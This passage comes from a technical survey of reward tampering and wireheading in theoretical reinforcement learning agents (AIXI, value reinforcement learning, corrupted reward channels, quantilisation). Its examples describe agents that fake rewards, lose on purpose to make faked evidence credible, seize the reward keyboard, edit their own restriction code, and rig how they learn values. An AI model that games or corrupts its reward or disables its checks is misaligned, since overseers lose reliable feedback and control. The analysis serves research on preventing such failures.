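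An embedded agent can be destroyed, and AIXI's mathematics already contains something similar. Because some programs AIXI considers never print another output, the probabilities it assigns to its next observation and reward can add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If AIXI assigns a probability of 0.6 to a high reward, 0.3 to a low one, and none to any other, its estimated chance of death at that step is 0.1.

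They prove that an agent maximising reward treats this missing probability exactly like a chance of entering a state that gives 0 reward for ever. The 0 follows from the formula, which adds nothing for futures that don't occur, and was not a deliberate choice. It makes the agent's attitude to death depend on the scale of its rewards.

Suppose the greenhouse agent earns 0.7 a day with γ = 0.9, and could instead flood its own computer. Tending the plants is worth 7 and flooding the computer is worth 0, so the agent protects itself. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that rewards range from −1 to 0, tending is worth −3 and flooding is still worth 0, so the agent floods the computer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same subtraction doesn't change the agent's choice. The model explicitly includes the state after the flood, so the reward there also falls, from 0 to −1 a day,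 which makes flooding worth −10 compared with −3 for tending.

Ring and Orseau's survival agent had rewards between 0 and 1. If the highest possible reward were 0 instead, holding the signal at its maximum forever would be worth no more than ceasing to exist, and if it were below 0, ceasing to exist would be better. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of continuing to improve itself. They acknowledge that such an agent is dangerous in its own way and that giving it a safe means of self-destruction is a serious design problem. The tripwire also works only if the agent cannot raise the maximum reward. If it could write a positive number into the memory cell that holds its reward, survival would again be worth more than death.

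AIXI also has trouble learning how much danger it is in. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses that agree on everything except that, under one of them, it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at each step. Every step it survives multiplies the relative weight of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9. After twenty steps it considers the safe hypothesis about eight times as likely, even if the dangerous one is true. Only its death could be evidence for the dangerous hypothesis, and it cannot learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, tends to zero regardless of the true risk. It may still believe that other actions, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal, because it gets no evidence that they are safe if it never takes them.

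Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, question whether missing probability means death. A program that stops printing may be a hypothesis that makes no further predictions. The missing 0.1 could then belong to any future, and the agent needs a rule for valuing futures it knows nothing about. They study one such rule, the Choquet integral, which here amounts to assuming the worst possible future.

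When rewards range from 0 to 1, the worst possible future has a reward of 0 at every step, so the death and ignorance readings give the same value. They differ when 0 is not a possible reward. In the paper's "perilous" environment, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but action 2 also has an even chance of ending the interaction. The reward at step *t* has weight 2^−*t*^. On the death reading, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3, so the agent chooses action 1. On the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow the last prediction is a reward of 1 at every later step. This raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 4/3, so the agent chooses action 2.

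Assuming the worst also removes the effect of shifting the rewards. With a range from −1 to 0, the worst future after the flood has a reward of −1 a day and a total value of −10, so the greenhouse agent goes back to its plants. The self-destructive behaviour thus depends on how the mathematics is interpreted, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism.

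They also accept that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose, and cite this as a reason to study agents with other goals. They extend AIXI to any continuous utility function over histories, meaning roughly that events in the remote future can change the total only slightly. Without this condition there may be no best policy. For example, if first pressing a button at step *t* gives a utility of 1 − 1/*t*, and there is no penalty for delay, waiting one more step is always better.

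The extension lets a designer drop the reward signal but does not provide a replacement. Because it scores histories, it also shares the weakness of Dewey's observation-utility maximisers, some of which would use a delusion box.

### Agents that predict their own actions

AIXI predicts what it will observe, given its actions, but it doesn't predict the actions. The most direct way to include AIXI in its own model is to treat actions, observations and rewards as one sequence and apply the universal prior to all of it. In their analysis of embeddedness failures, Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI, or JAIXI. Each of its hypotheses covers both the world and the agent's behaviour, so every action it takes is evidence for the hypotheses that predicted it.

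Wyeth and Hutter show that this can prevent JAIXI from learning a very simple environment. The agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and its reward always equals its action. JAIXI never learns this rule if it takes a certain infinite sequence of actions. Along that sequence, the probability it gives to the true record of rewards shrinks towards zero, while AIXI's probability for the same record stays above a fixed positive number. No computer program could generate the sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether JAIXI would ever choose it. If JAIXI rescales its predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, it can learn any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. It is an open problem whether this fix also works in environments that involve chance.

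JAIXI does not change the conclusion about reward, because it maximises a reward that arrives from the environment, just as AIXI does. In the copying environment, the agent fully controls its reward, but an agent that failed to learn the rule might also fail to exploit that control. This failure of prediction would be no use as a safeguard, since the same agent might fail to learn its task.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* raises a further objection to JAIXI, while noting that Wyeth and Hutter built it to illustrate failures, not as a solution. Like AIXI, JAIXI is probably too hard to compute to appear among its own hypotheses, so the history it produces with an ordinary environment may match none of them. The paper's 2025 framework has agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, in a way that lets several agents form consistent predictions of one another.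 Agents that recognise that others reason as they do can then cooperate in ways that AIXI cannot. Because the framework changes what an agent can foresee, including how other agents will respond to it, but not what the agent maximises, it gives a reward maximiser no new reason to leave the reward process alone.

AIXI and the other universal agents previously proved optimal all build an explicit model of their environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim, 2026) introduces a universal agent, AIQI, that instead weighs return-predictors. Each predictor takes the history and a possible action and gives probabilities for the total reward that will follow. Kim proves that in the long run AIQI's expected reward comes within a small margin ε of the best achievable. The proof requires a "grain of truth" condition, roughly that the correct predictor is among those the agent considers.

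AIQI addresses a different problem from JAIXI, but its guarantee also bears on whether an agent would take control of its reward. If taking over the grower's keyboard stayed possible and would always raise the agent's expected reward by more than ε, an agent that tended the plants honestly forever would fall short of the guarantee. A designer therefore can't rule out an agent intervening in the provision of reward merely by building it without a model of the world. But AIQI has no explicit hypotheses about whether reward comes from the plants or from the keystroke, so an argument about how an agent weighs those hypotheses doesn't apply to it directly.

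## Value reinforcement learning

A reward agent is easy to instruct but gains from faking its rewards. Giving the agent a utility function instead removes that incentive, but someone has to write the function. In 2016 Everitt and Hutter tried to combine easy instruction with no incentive to fake rewards. In their approach, value reinforcement learning, the agent treats each reward as evidence about a utility function it does not know. This alone does not help, because an agent that can fake its rewards can also fake the evidence. They therefore restrict which actions the agent may take, and prove that under this restriction it has no incentive to fake its rewards.

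### Reward as evidence

The model covers a single decision. The agent takes an action *a*, which leads to a state *s*. A principal, such as the grower, scores that state with the true utility function *u*\*. This score is the inner reward, *ř*, which in this model is the intended reward. The agent never sees it. What reaches the agent is the observed reward *r*, after the state's delusion function *d*~*s*~ has acted on the score:

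$$\check r = u^*(s), \qquad r = d_s(\check r)$$

The delusion function *d*~*s*~ is part of the state, so the agent's actions can change it. If nothing has interfered with the score, *d*~*s*~ leaves it unchanged. If the agent has rigged the computer in the shed to report 10 every evening, *d*~*s*~ turns every score into 10. The model can also represent a grower who mistakes a poster of ripe tomatoes for the plants. In that case, *d*~*s*~ turns the score the plants deserve into the one the grower types.

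The agent holds two sets of beliefs. *B* describes what will happen: *B*(*s*|*a*) is the probability that an action leads to a state, and *B*(*r*|*s*) is the probability of observing a reward there. *C* describes what states are worth. It begins with a prior probability *C*(*u*) for each candidate utility function *u*. Each candidate fixes the reward for every state, so *C*(*r*|*s*,*u*) is 1 if *u*(*s*) = *r* and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the candidates gives *C*(*r*|*s*), the probability that the state deserves that reward, and Bayes' rule gives the agent's belief after seeing a reward:

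$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_u C(r\mid s,u)\,C(u), \qquad C(u\mid s,r)=\frac{C(r\mid s,u)\,C(u)}{C(r\mid s)}$$

Suppose the greenhouse agent has fixed its score at 10 and let the plants die. *B* then gives a score of 10 a probability close to 1, but *C* gives it only the combined weight of the candidates that assign 10 to dead plants, which is probably small.

### The unconstrained agent

Everitt and Hutter define the value of an action as

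$$V(a)=\sum_{s} B(s\mid a)\sum_{r} B(r\mid s)\sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)$$

For each state and reward that might follow an action, the agent works out what it would then believe about the utility function and uses those beliefs to score the state. An unconstrained agent takes the action with the highest value.

This agent turns out to be an ordinary reward maximiser. Once a reward *r* arrives, the update eliminates every candidate that assigns anything else to the state. All the surviving candidates assign it exactly *r*, so their average is *r* too:

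$$\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)=r \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V(a)=\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r$$

The right-hand side is the reward agent's formula. The proof requires that, for each reward the agent might observe, at least one candidate allows it, since otherwise *C*(*r*|*s*) is 0 and Bayes' rule divides by zero.

The paper's example is a chess-playing agent whose reward can be −1, 0 or 1. The agent can steer the game to a neutral position or lose on purpose, and in either case it can apply any delusion function. It considers two utility functions. Both assign 0 to the neutral position, but *u*~1~ assigns −1 to losing and *u*~2~ assigns 1. The agent gives a probability of 2/3 to *u*~1~, which is the true function, and 1/3 to *u*~2~.

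If the agent loses and fakes a reward of 1, only *u*~2~ can explain that reward, so the probability of *u*~2~ rises from 1/3 to 1. Losing is worth 1 under *u*~2~, so the plan has a value of 1, while the neutral position is worth 0 under both functions. The agent therefore loses on purpose and fakes the reward as evidence that losing was the goal.

An ordinary reward maximiser would do just as well by faking a reward of 1 in the neutral position. Neither candidate can account for a 1 there, so the update is undefined, and Everitt and Hutter give the position a value of 0 whatever the delusion. Their agent therefore has to lose for its faked reward to be credible.

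### Consistency-preserving actions

The faked reward creates a disagreement between the agent's two sets of beliefs. After a deliberate loss with a faked signal, *B* gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, while *C* gives it 1/3. Everitt and Hutter call an action consistency-preserving if *B* and *C* agree about every reward in every state the action could lead to:

$$B(s\mid a)>0 \;\Longrightarrow\; B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every } r$$

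The constrained agent takes the consistency-preserving action with the highest *V*. The designer only has to be able to query the agent for the two probabilities, and does not have to list the possible ways of tampering or find the part of a neural network that represents the agent's own sensors.

The proof of the theorem starts by replacing *B*(*r*|*s*) with *C*(*r*|*s*) in the formula for *V*, which is valid for a consistency-preserving action. Expanding the updated belief by Bayes' rule puts the same *C*(*r*|*s*) in the denominator, so the two cancel. This leaves *C*(*u*) times the sum of *C*(*r*|*s*,*u*) over all rewards. The sum is 1 because each candidate allows exactly one reward in each state.

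$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(r\mid s,u)\,C(u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u)\sum_r C(r\mid s,u)=C(u)$$

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The value no longer depends on the observed reward. The agent now ranks its permitted actions as a utility agent would, using the weighted average of the candidate utility functions as its own.

In the chess example, the restriction reverses the agent's choice:

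| Action | Reward the agent expects to observe | *V*(*a*) | Consistency-preserving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the neutral position honestly | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Lose honestly | −1 with probability 2/3, 1 with probability 1/3 | −1/3 | Yes |
| Lose and always report 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Lose and swap −1 with 1 | 1 with probability 2/3, −1 with probability 1/3 | 1/3 | No |

Everitt and Hutter describe both the swap and a delusion that always reports 0 as consistency-preserving. But by their own definition, neither preserves consistency in the losing position, where *C* gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1/3 and a reward of 0 a probability of zero. If the definition did not exclude the swap there, *V* would rank losing with the swap above honest play.

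### Conservation of expected ethics

The constrained agent can still learn from the reward which utility function is right, for example when it loses without tampering with the reward. But it cannot choose an action in order to push its beliefs in a particular direction. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change an agent's belief that there is milk inside, but seeing milk should. A self-deluding agent is like someone who looks in the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

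This is a version of what Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, calls conservation of expected ethics. In his example, an agent considers it equally likely that cakes or deaths are valuable. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is valuable.

Suppose the agent judges its future actions by its present beliefs. If it asks, it will then either bake one cake or cause three deaths, with equal probability. It counts each outcome at half value, so asking is worth 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. An agent that judges each outcome by the beliefs it will hold at that point values asking at 2, so it asks. Everitt and Hutter therefore define *V* using the later beliefs. An agent built to maximise the simplified formula directly, with *C*(*u*) updated after each step, would have a reason to avoid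 learning.

Using the later beliefs creates a different problem if the agent can predict the answer. If it knows that the answer will be cakes, asking is worth only 1, while not asking and leaving its beliefs about the utility function unchanged is still worth 1.5. Conservation of expected ethics rules this out by requiring that, whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to assign to a utility function later equals the probability it assigns now. An agent that can predict the answer must therefore already have adopted it.

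Armstrong also shows that this condition is too weak. Suppose an agent can make three of one item or one of the other, where the items are cakes and deaths. It doesn't yet know which is harder to make, but it expects to hear that the harder one is the valuable one. Hearing this would cut its expected utility from 1.5 to 1, so it has a reason not to listen. The condition still holds, because the two items are in symmetrical positions and the expected probability that each is the valuable one stays at one half. Armstrong therefore requires these expected probabilities to stay the same given any fact, including which item is harder to make. The consistency restriction applies to each possible state separately, so it also excludes this case if the state settles which item is harder.

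The constraint still permits some manipulation. The post *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* imagines an AI that learns its values by asking people questions. It could build a robot that randomly rewires people to answer one way or the other, or one that predicts their answers and rewires them to give the opposite ones. Both conserve expected ethics. The chess example has the same problem if the agent gives each utility function a probability of 1/2. Swapping −1 with 1 then leaves the probability of each reward unchanged, so the swap is permitted. The agent expects to gain nothing from the swap, but would learn the wrong utility function if it happened.

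### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter tested the idea in a model with 20 states. Each state combines one of five inner states, which represent everything in the world except the delusion, with one of four delusion functions. One function leaves the reward unchanged, one reverses its sign, one always reports −3 and one always reports 3. The possible rewards are the integers from −3 to 3, and the ten candidate utility functions combine constants, straight lines and sine waves. The agent chooses its state directly.

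The reward maximiser always chose a state with an observed reward of 3. The constrained agent first inferred *C*(*u*) with high precision from its reward predictions in two states that the researchers had told it were undeluded, then chose a consistency-preserving action. Under most settings, only undeluded states passed the consistency test. Even the sign reversal usually failed it, because the prior over the ten functions was not symmetrical.

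The experiment confirms that the calculation works, but the researchers made it easy. They built the agent's reward predictions from a prior over the same ten functions that the agent later considered, so an exact match was available. They also carefully chose the two undeluded states, and the agent knew exactly what each choice would do.

### What the theorem assumes

The designer has to ensure that *B* and *C* agree wherever there is no delusion, as the theorem requires. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few situations in which the agent is certainly not deluding itself, perhaps by running it under supervision, and solving for the *C*(*u*) that reproduces its reward predictions there. In the chess example, a loss without delusion would be enough. The agent predicts −1 with probability 2/3, and only *u*~1~ assigns −1 there, so *C*(*u*~1~) must be 2/3. The neutral position would not help,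 because both functions assign it 0. In general, the designer needs at least as many undeluded states as the number of utility functions divided by the number of rewards, so two states could suffice for ten functions and seven rewards. For a goal such as a good greenhouse, nobody has a short list of candidate functions, and how well the method works when none of the candidates fits exactly is an open question.

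The designer could instead start from *C* and construct a matching *B*, but this requires a model of how each state distorts the reward. A designer with such a model could have the agent maximise the expected inner reward and would not need the restriction.

The restriction is also very strict, because *B* and *C* must match exactly in every state with nonzero probability. An agent that never rules anything out would assign some small probability to a broken sensor after almost any action, so it might have no permitted actions left. Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one permitted action exists, and leave open whether the requirement could be relaxed to an approximate or average match.

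A further assumption is that delusion happens only on purpose. The agent updates on the observed reward as if it were the inner reward, which is legitimate only while the two are equal. Everitt and Hutter argue that they will be equal because tampering usually takes deliberate effort and the theorem shows that the agent has no motive for it. They add that designers of ordinary reinforcement learners already assume that the reward they send is the reward that arrives. Everitt and Hutter accept that the agent might still delude itself by accident, or that someone else might delude it.

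If the agent applied the same updating rule every day and the grower once mistyped an 8 as a 3, the agent would permanently eliminate the true utility function. Each candidate allows only one reward per state, so a single contradictory reading reduces its probability to 0. A rule that allowed for errors would avoid this, but the designer would have to specify how likely each error is. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn these probabilities from data, because it never observes the intended reward.

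The restriction also leaves *V* unchanged, so *V* still ranks the faked loss highest. The theorem assumes that the agent always obeys the restriction and has no action that removes it. But the greenhouse controller's restriction would be code on the computer in the shed, and the agent might be able to edit it.

### Utility functions that value delusion

Even an agent that honestly maximises a utility function will delude itself if that function favours deluded states. Everitt and Hutter call this direct wireheading, in contrast to faking evidence for an easier utility function. Their example is the function

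$$u^{\mathrm{RL}}(s)=d_s(u'(s))$$

Here *u*′ is some ordinary way of scoring the world, and *u*^RL^ is the score after any tampering. *u*^RL^ is highest in a state whose delusion function always reports the maximum. A value learner could hardly rule out *u*^RL^ by experience, because it fits the observed reward whether or not anyone has tampered with that reward. After the grower's typing error, the learner would rule out the true utility function but keep *u*^RL^.

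The consistency restriction gives some protection against faked rewards. A state that always reports 1 passes the test only if every candidate utility function with any weight assigns that state a utility of 1. But if *u*^RL^ had all the weight, faking the reward would pass the test and would also be the agent's goal.

The remedy is to admit only candidate utility functions that depend on the inner state and ignore the delusion function. The agent then has no incentive for direct wireheading. If tampering can change a candidate's score, but by at most ε, the incentive is correspondingly small. Everitt and Hutter tentatively suggest functions that score every small patch of the agent's representation of the world by the same rule and add up the scores. A delusion box occupies few patches, so it would have little effect on the total. This approach assumes that the representation is laid out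 like the world and that the principal cares about all parts of the world about equally. Everitt and Hutter also suggest that the problem may be minor, because functions like *u*^RL^ might have very little prior weight.

### Learning from what people do

An agent could learn a utility function from human behaviour instead of scores. In inverse reinforcement learning, it watches what people do and infers what they want. In apprenticeship learning, it can ask them what to do. Everitt and Hutter fit both methods into their framework by letting *r* stand for a person's action or recommendation. The agent could tamper with this evidence as it could with scores. Everitt and Hutter expect that the consistency restriction could be adapted to these methods, but do not prove it.

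*CIRL Wireheading* gives an example for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a human supervisor's preferences from the supervisor's actions and tries to satisfy them. There are two states, and the supervisor prefers the one in which the agent's observations are accurate. In the other state, the supervisor acts to leave, but the agent misperceives this as a different action. The best explanation of what the agent sees is that the supervisor likes that state, so after an initial period of learning the agent stays there permanently. The supervisor cannot correct the mistake from the accurate state, because no action available there gives evidence about which state is better.

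A commenter on the post objected that the example depends on a faulty observation, and suggested using a supervisor who acts against their own preferences instead. The post's author replied that drugs or propaganda could cause this, and that the same model would cover it. In both versions the agent becomes deluded without planning to deceive itself. This contradicts the assumption that delusion happens only on purpose, so a restriction that only removes the motive would not be enough.

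### More than one decision

The 2016 theorem covers only one action and one reward, but the grower types a score every evening. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) extends the restriction to many steps. The agent has a separate reward predictor, which learns a reward function from data that people supply. The agent may follow a policy only if the probability it expects the predictor to assign to each candidate reward function later equals the probability the predictor assigns now.

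They prove that this agent has no direct incentive to corrupt the data. If two policies lead to the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, and differ only in the data the predictor receives, the agent is indifferent between them. The proof works only if the beliefs balance given each possible sequence of actions and observations, much as Armstrong required them to balance given any fact.

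The many-step result is narrower than the original. The agent may still prefer a policy that corrupts the data as a side effect, and the corrupted data may then lead the predictor to favour that policy. Sometimes no policy passes the test, for example when the agent can foresee exactly what the predictor will learn. Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the expected belief with the belief a default policy would produce, which helps somewhat. The later paper by Everitt and colleagues, which supersedes their 2018 report, turns to other designs, such as learning the intended reward directly.

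Balanced beliefs can also fail over many steps in the way the rewired humans illustrate. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the expected reward function it will end up with. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse by every candidate reward function. But they also describe a chess-playing agent that will play white and want white to win if a coin lands heads, and play black and want black to win if it lands tails. Before the toss, the agent can reverse which side it will want to win, but not which side it will play. The probability that it will want white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

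Armstrong and colleagues define a property stronger than unriggability. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the learned reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot affect. They illustrate the difference with a small simulated world in which an agent can ask either parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. If all four combinations of answers are equally likely, the process is unriggable. The agent asks the father, who is nearer, and expects a reward of 5.2, but if the mother's answer is the correct one, its true expected reward is 2.45. An uninfluenceable agent that treats only the mother's answer as decisive gets 5.0. They warn that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so its designers have to settle a great deal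 in advance.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a practical method that limits what an agent learns instead of what it does. The agent acts freely, but when an observed reward differs noticeably from the reward its own model predicted, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It scores both copies by the agent's present estimates of reward and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. The method applies the older idea that an agent should judge changes to itself by its present values, but it does not extend the consistency theorem.

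Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robot-control tasks. The standard learners exploited the faulty rewards, while the modified ones performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Like the consistency restriction, the method needs a trusted starting point, here a set of experiences free of reward hacking. In the task closest to the delusion box, a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato, and the researchers gave the scoring step a model of the world that the bucket did not affect. They also prove that if the agent's estimates are within ε of the intended performance, accepting an experience can reduce that performance by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out, but the method does not guarantee that ε is small.

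## What can be learned from a reward that may be corrupted

In the 2016 model of value reinforcement learning, a reward is reliable evidence unless the agent has chosen to tamper with it. But a reward can also be wrong without tampering, because a sensor fails, a grower mistypes a score or the reward program has a bug. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) treats tampering and these errors as one problem and examines what an agent can learn about the intended reward when the reward signal may be wrong.

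Their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, has a finite set of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. Each state *s* has a true reward *Ṙ*(*s*) between 0 and 1, which is the intended reward. A corruption function *C*~*s*~, which can differ from state to state, turns it into the reward the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

Where nothing is wrong, *C*~*s*~ leaves the reward unchanged. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, where *C*~*s*~ turns every reward into 1. The definition of corruption also covers cases without tampering, such as a boat-racing program that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, lost every race and still scored highly because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing.

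### Two worlds with the same observations

The paper measures failure by regret, the difference between the intended reward an agent collects and what the best policy for that world would have collected. With *Ġ*~*t*~ for the expected total of intended reward up to time *t*, the regret of a policy π in a world μ is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mu,\pi,s_0,t)=\max_{\pi'}\dot G_t(\mu,\pi',s_0)-\dot G_t(\mu,\pi,s_0)$$

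The worst-case regret over a class of worlds *M* is the largest value this takes in any of them. The no-free-lunch theorem supposes that the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and that the class includes every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy π, starting state *s*~0~ and time *t*,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(M,\pi,s_0,t)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\check\pi}\mathrm{Reg}(M,\check\pi,s_0,t)$$

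No policy can bring its worst-case regret below half that of the worst policy there is.

The proof pairs each world with a second world that has the opposite intended rewards but looks the same to the agent. Suppose the greenhouse agent spends each day either tending the plants or entering scores at the grower's keyboard.

| | Tending the plants | At the keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward, both worlds | 0.7 | 1 |
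| Intended reward, world A | 0.7 | 0 |
| Intended reward, world B | 0.3 | 1 |

In world A the keyboard inflates the score, while in world B the keyboard score is right and the score for tending is too high. The agent observes the same things in both worlds, so any policy behaves identically in them. A policy that spends *n* of 100 days at the keyboard loses 0.7*n* in world A and 0.7(100 − *n*) in world B, compared with the best policy for each world. The two losses always add up to 70, so at least one of them is 35 or more, which is half the largest possible loss in either world.

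The theorem concerns only the worst case and allows a factor of two between policies, so the paper's conclusions are too loose in saying that no agent can outperform a random one. An agent that rightly considers world B far-fetched will do well in world A, but its preference for A must come from its prior beliefs, since nothing it observes favours A over B. The claim that no observation refutes the proximal model relies on a similar pair of hypotheses.

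### When only a few states are corrupt

Every state has to be corrupt in at least one of the two mirror worlds, so at least half the states must be corrupt in one of them. The proof doesn't apply if the designer can rule out that much corruption. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that some states are safe, such as those in which the agent is back in the laboratory, and that at most *q* of the others are corrupt. They considered assuming instead that the observed reward is always within some small ε of the intended one, but all their examples violate this, including the robot in the shower, which observes a reward of 1 when the intended reward is about 0.

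An agent that learns only from its reward can do badly even when few states are corrupt. The paper compares an ordinary reward maximiser with an agent that treats observed reward purely as evidence and maximises the intended reward it expects. The environment is easy for both agents, since they can reach every state, stay in any state, and find many high rewards. Even so, in some classes of worlds with only two corrupt states, both agents have an average regret of 1 − 1/*n* per step, where *n* is the number of states not known to be safe. With 100 such states, the average regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

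The second agent's failure is the surprising one. After visiting every state, it settles on the one it thinks best. But another world in the class produces the same observations, and in that world the chosen state has the lowest intended reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. Only those two states need to be corrupt. This is again a worst case, and the agent does badly only in worlds it had thought less likely. Still, it means that treating reward as evidence, as value reinforcement learning does, gives no guarantee unless the agent also knows something about how that evidence is corrupted.

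### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it. If a robot observes a reward of 1 while standing in the shower, nothing it observes elsewhere can show that this reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, in which an agent in one state can receive information about the reward of another. While in the kitchen, for example, the robot could ask someone what standing in the shower is worth.

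Suppose there are two places, each with an intended reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them gives false readings. An ordinary learner observes 0 in the first place and 1 in the second. Either reading could be false, so the intended rewards could be (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1). With decoupled feedback, each place gives readings for both places. If both report (0, 1), that must be right, because it could only be wrong if both places were corrupt. If the two reports disagreed, the agent could not tell which was right.

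The general condition is that each state's reward must be observable either from at least one safe state or from more than 2*q* states. In the second case at most *q* of the reports can be wrong, so the majority is right. If the agent can also get from any state to any other, some policy learns the whole intended reward function in a finite expected time, and the average regret of the agent that treats reward as evidence then falls to zero. The proof uses a random walk, and its bound on the time is so large that it gives little indication of how fast the reward can be learned. For an open grid of 25 squares with five possible moves, the bound is about 8 × 10^16 steps.

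Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only if there is no corruption. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is a borderline case, because a supervisor's action mostly carries information about nearby states. The two-state example, in which the agent settles in the state where it misperceives its supervisor, does not meet the condition. Careful human evaluations that the agent receives back in the laboratory can meet it, and so can stories, which can describe any situation and reach the agent almost anywhere.

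The result applies better to a broken sensor than to a capable agent that tampers. It assumes that corruption depends only on where the agent is, and the paper leaves open what happens if the agent can change the corruption function, for instance by building a delusion box. The description of the state could include the tampering, so that every place in the greenhouse has two versions, one with the reward program intact and one with it altered. But then half of all states may be corrupt, and more than 2*q* observers would exceed the total number of states. Only a safe state could help, and the agent would have to be willing and able to return to it.

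### Picking at random among good options

Decoupled feedback requires richer data. The paper's other remedy, quantilisation, uses only the observed reward but has the agent pursue it less hard. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximiser that is told to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser picks at random from the best-scoring options instead of taking the very best. *Embedded Agency* compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains a single rotten apple.

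In the 2017 version, the agent explores every state, draws one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. If high rewards are plentiful, at least a share 1 − δ of the states passes the threshold. At most *q* of these are corrupt and might be worth nothing. With |*S*| states in all, the average intended reward is therefore at least

$$\delta\left(1-\frac{q}{(1-\delta)\,|S|}\right)$$

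A higher threshold improves the honest states in the draw but leaves fewer of them to outnumber the corrupt ones. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(*q*/|*S*|), which gives

$$\text{average regret}\;\le\;1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2$$

If one state in a thousand is corrupt, the regret is at most about 0.06, while the two other agents could have a regret of nearly 1. If one in ten is corrupt, the bound rises to about 0.53.

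Randomness helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones a reward maximiser would choose. Many learning programs occasionally take a random action, but if ninety-nine actions lead to the corrupt state and one to the good state, a random action will usually lead to the corrupt one. The quantiliser instead chooses at random among states, so the number of actions leading to each makes no difference. Where the agent can't keep getting reward by staying in one state, it must choose at random among policies that get their reward from different states. The paper defines such an agent but describes it as unsuitable for practical use, since it has to evaluate every fixed policy first.

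Everitt and colleagues compared the simple version with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action, on a small grid. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but an intended reward of 0, one to four goal tiles had a genuine reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The table shows the average intended reward over 100 runs of a million steps.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
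|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

An even draw between the goal tiles and the corrupt tile would give 0.6 with two goal tiles and 0.72 with four, and the quantiliser's results are close to both. With one goal tile it would give 0.45, so at δ = 0.8 the agent must have ended up on the corrupt tile far more often than chance. The regret bound doesn't cover any of these grids, because it requires high rewards to be plentiful and most of the tiles give only 0.1. Results also varied widely between runs, as expected when an agent makes one random choice and sticks to it.

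The bound depends on the number of states, which depends on how the designer divides up the world. *Embedded Agency* raises the same difficulty about where an agent would get a trusted distribution to draw from. One possible source is human behavior. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, had agents imitate only the human demonstrations that scored best on a flawed reward. An agent that draws from the top tenth takes any action at most ten times as often as the demonstrators did, so an exploit they almost never used stays rare. The guarantee holds only if the flawed reward does not understate performance by more than a fixed amount. If there is no limit on the understatement, only plain imitation gives a guarantee.

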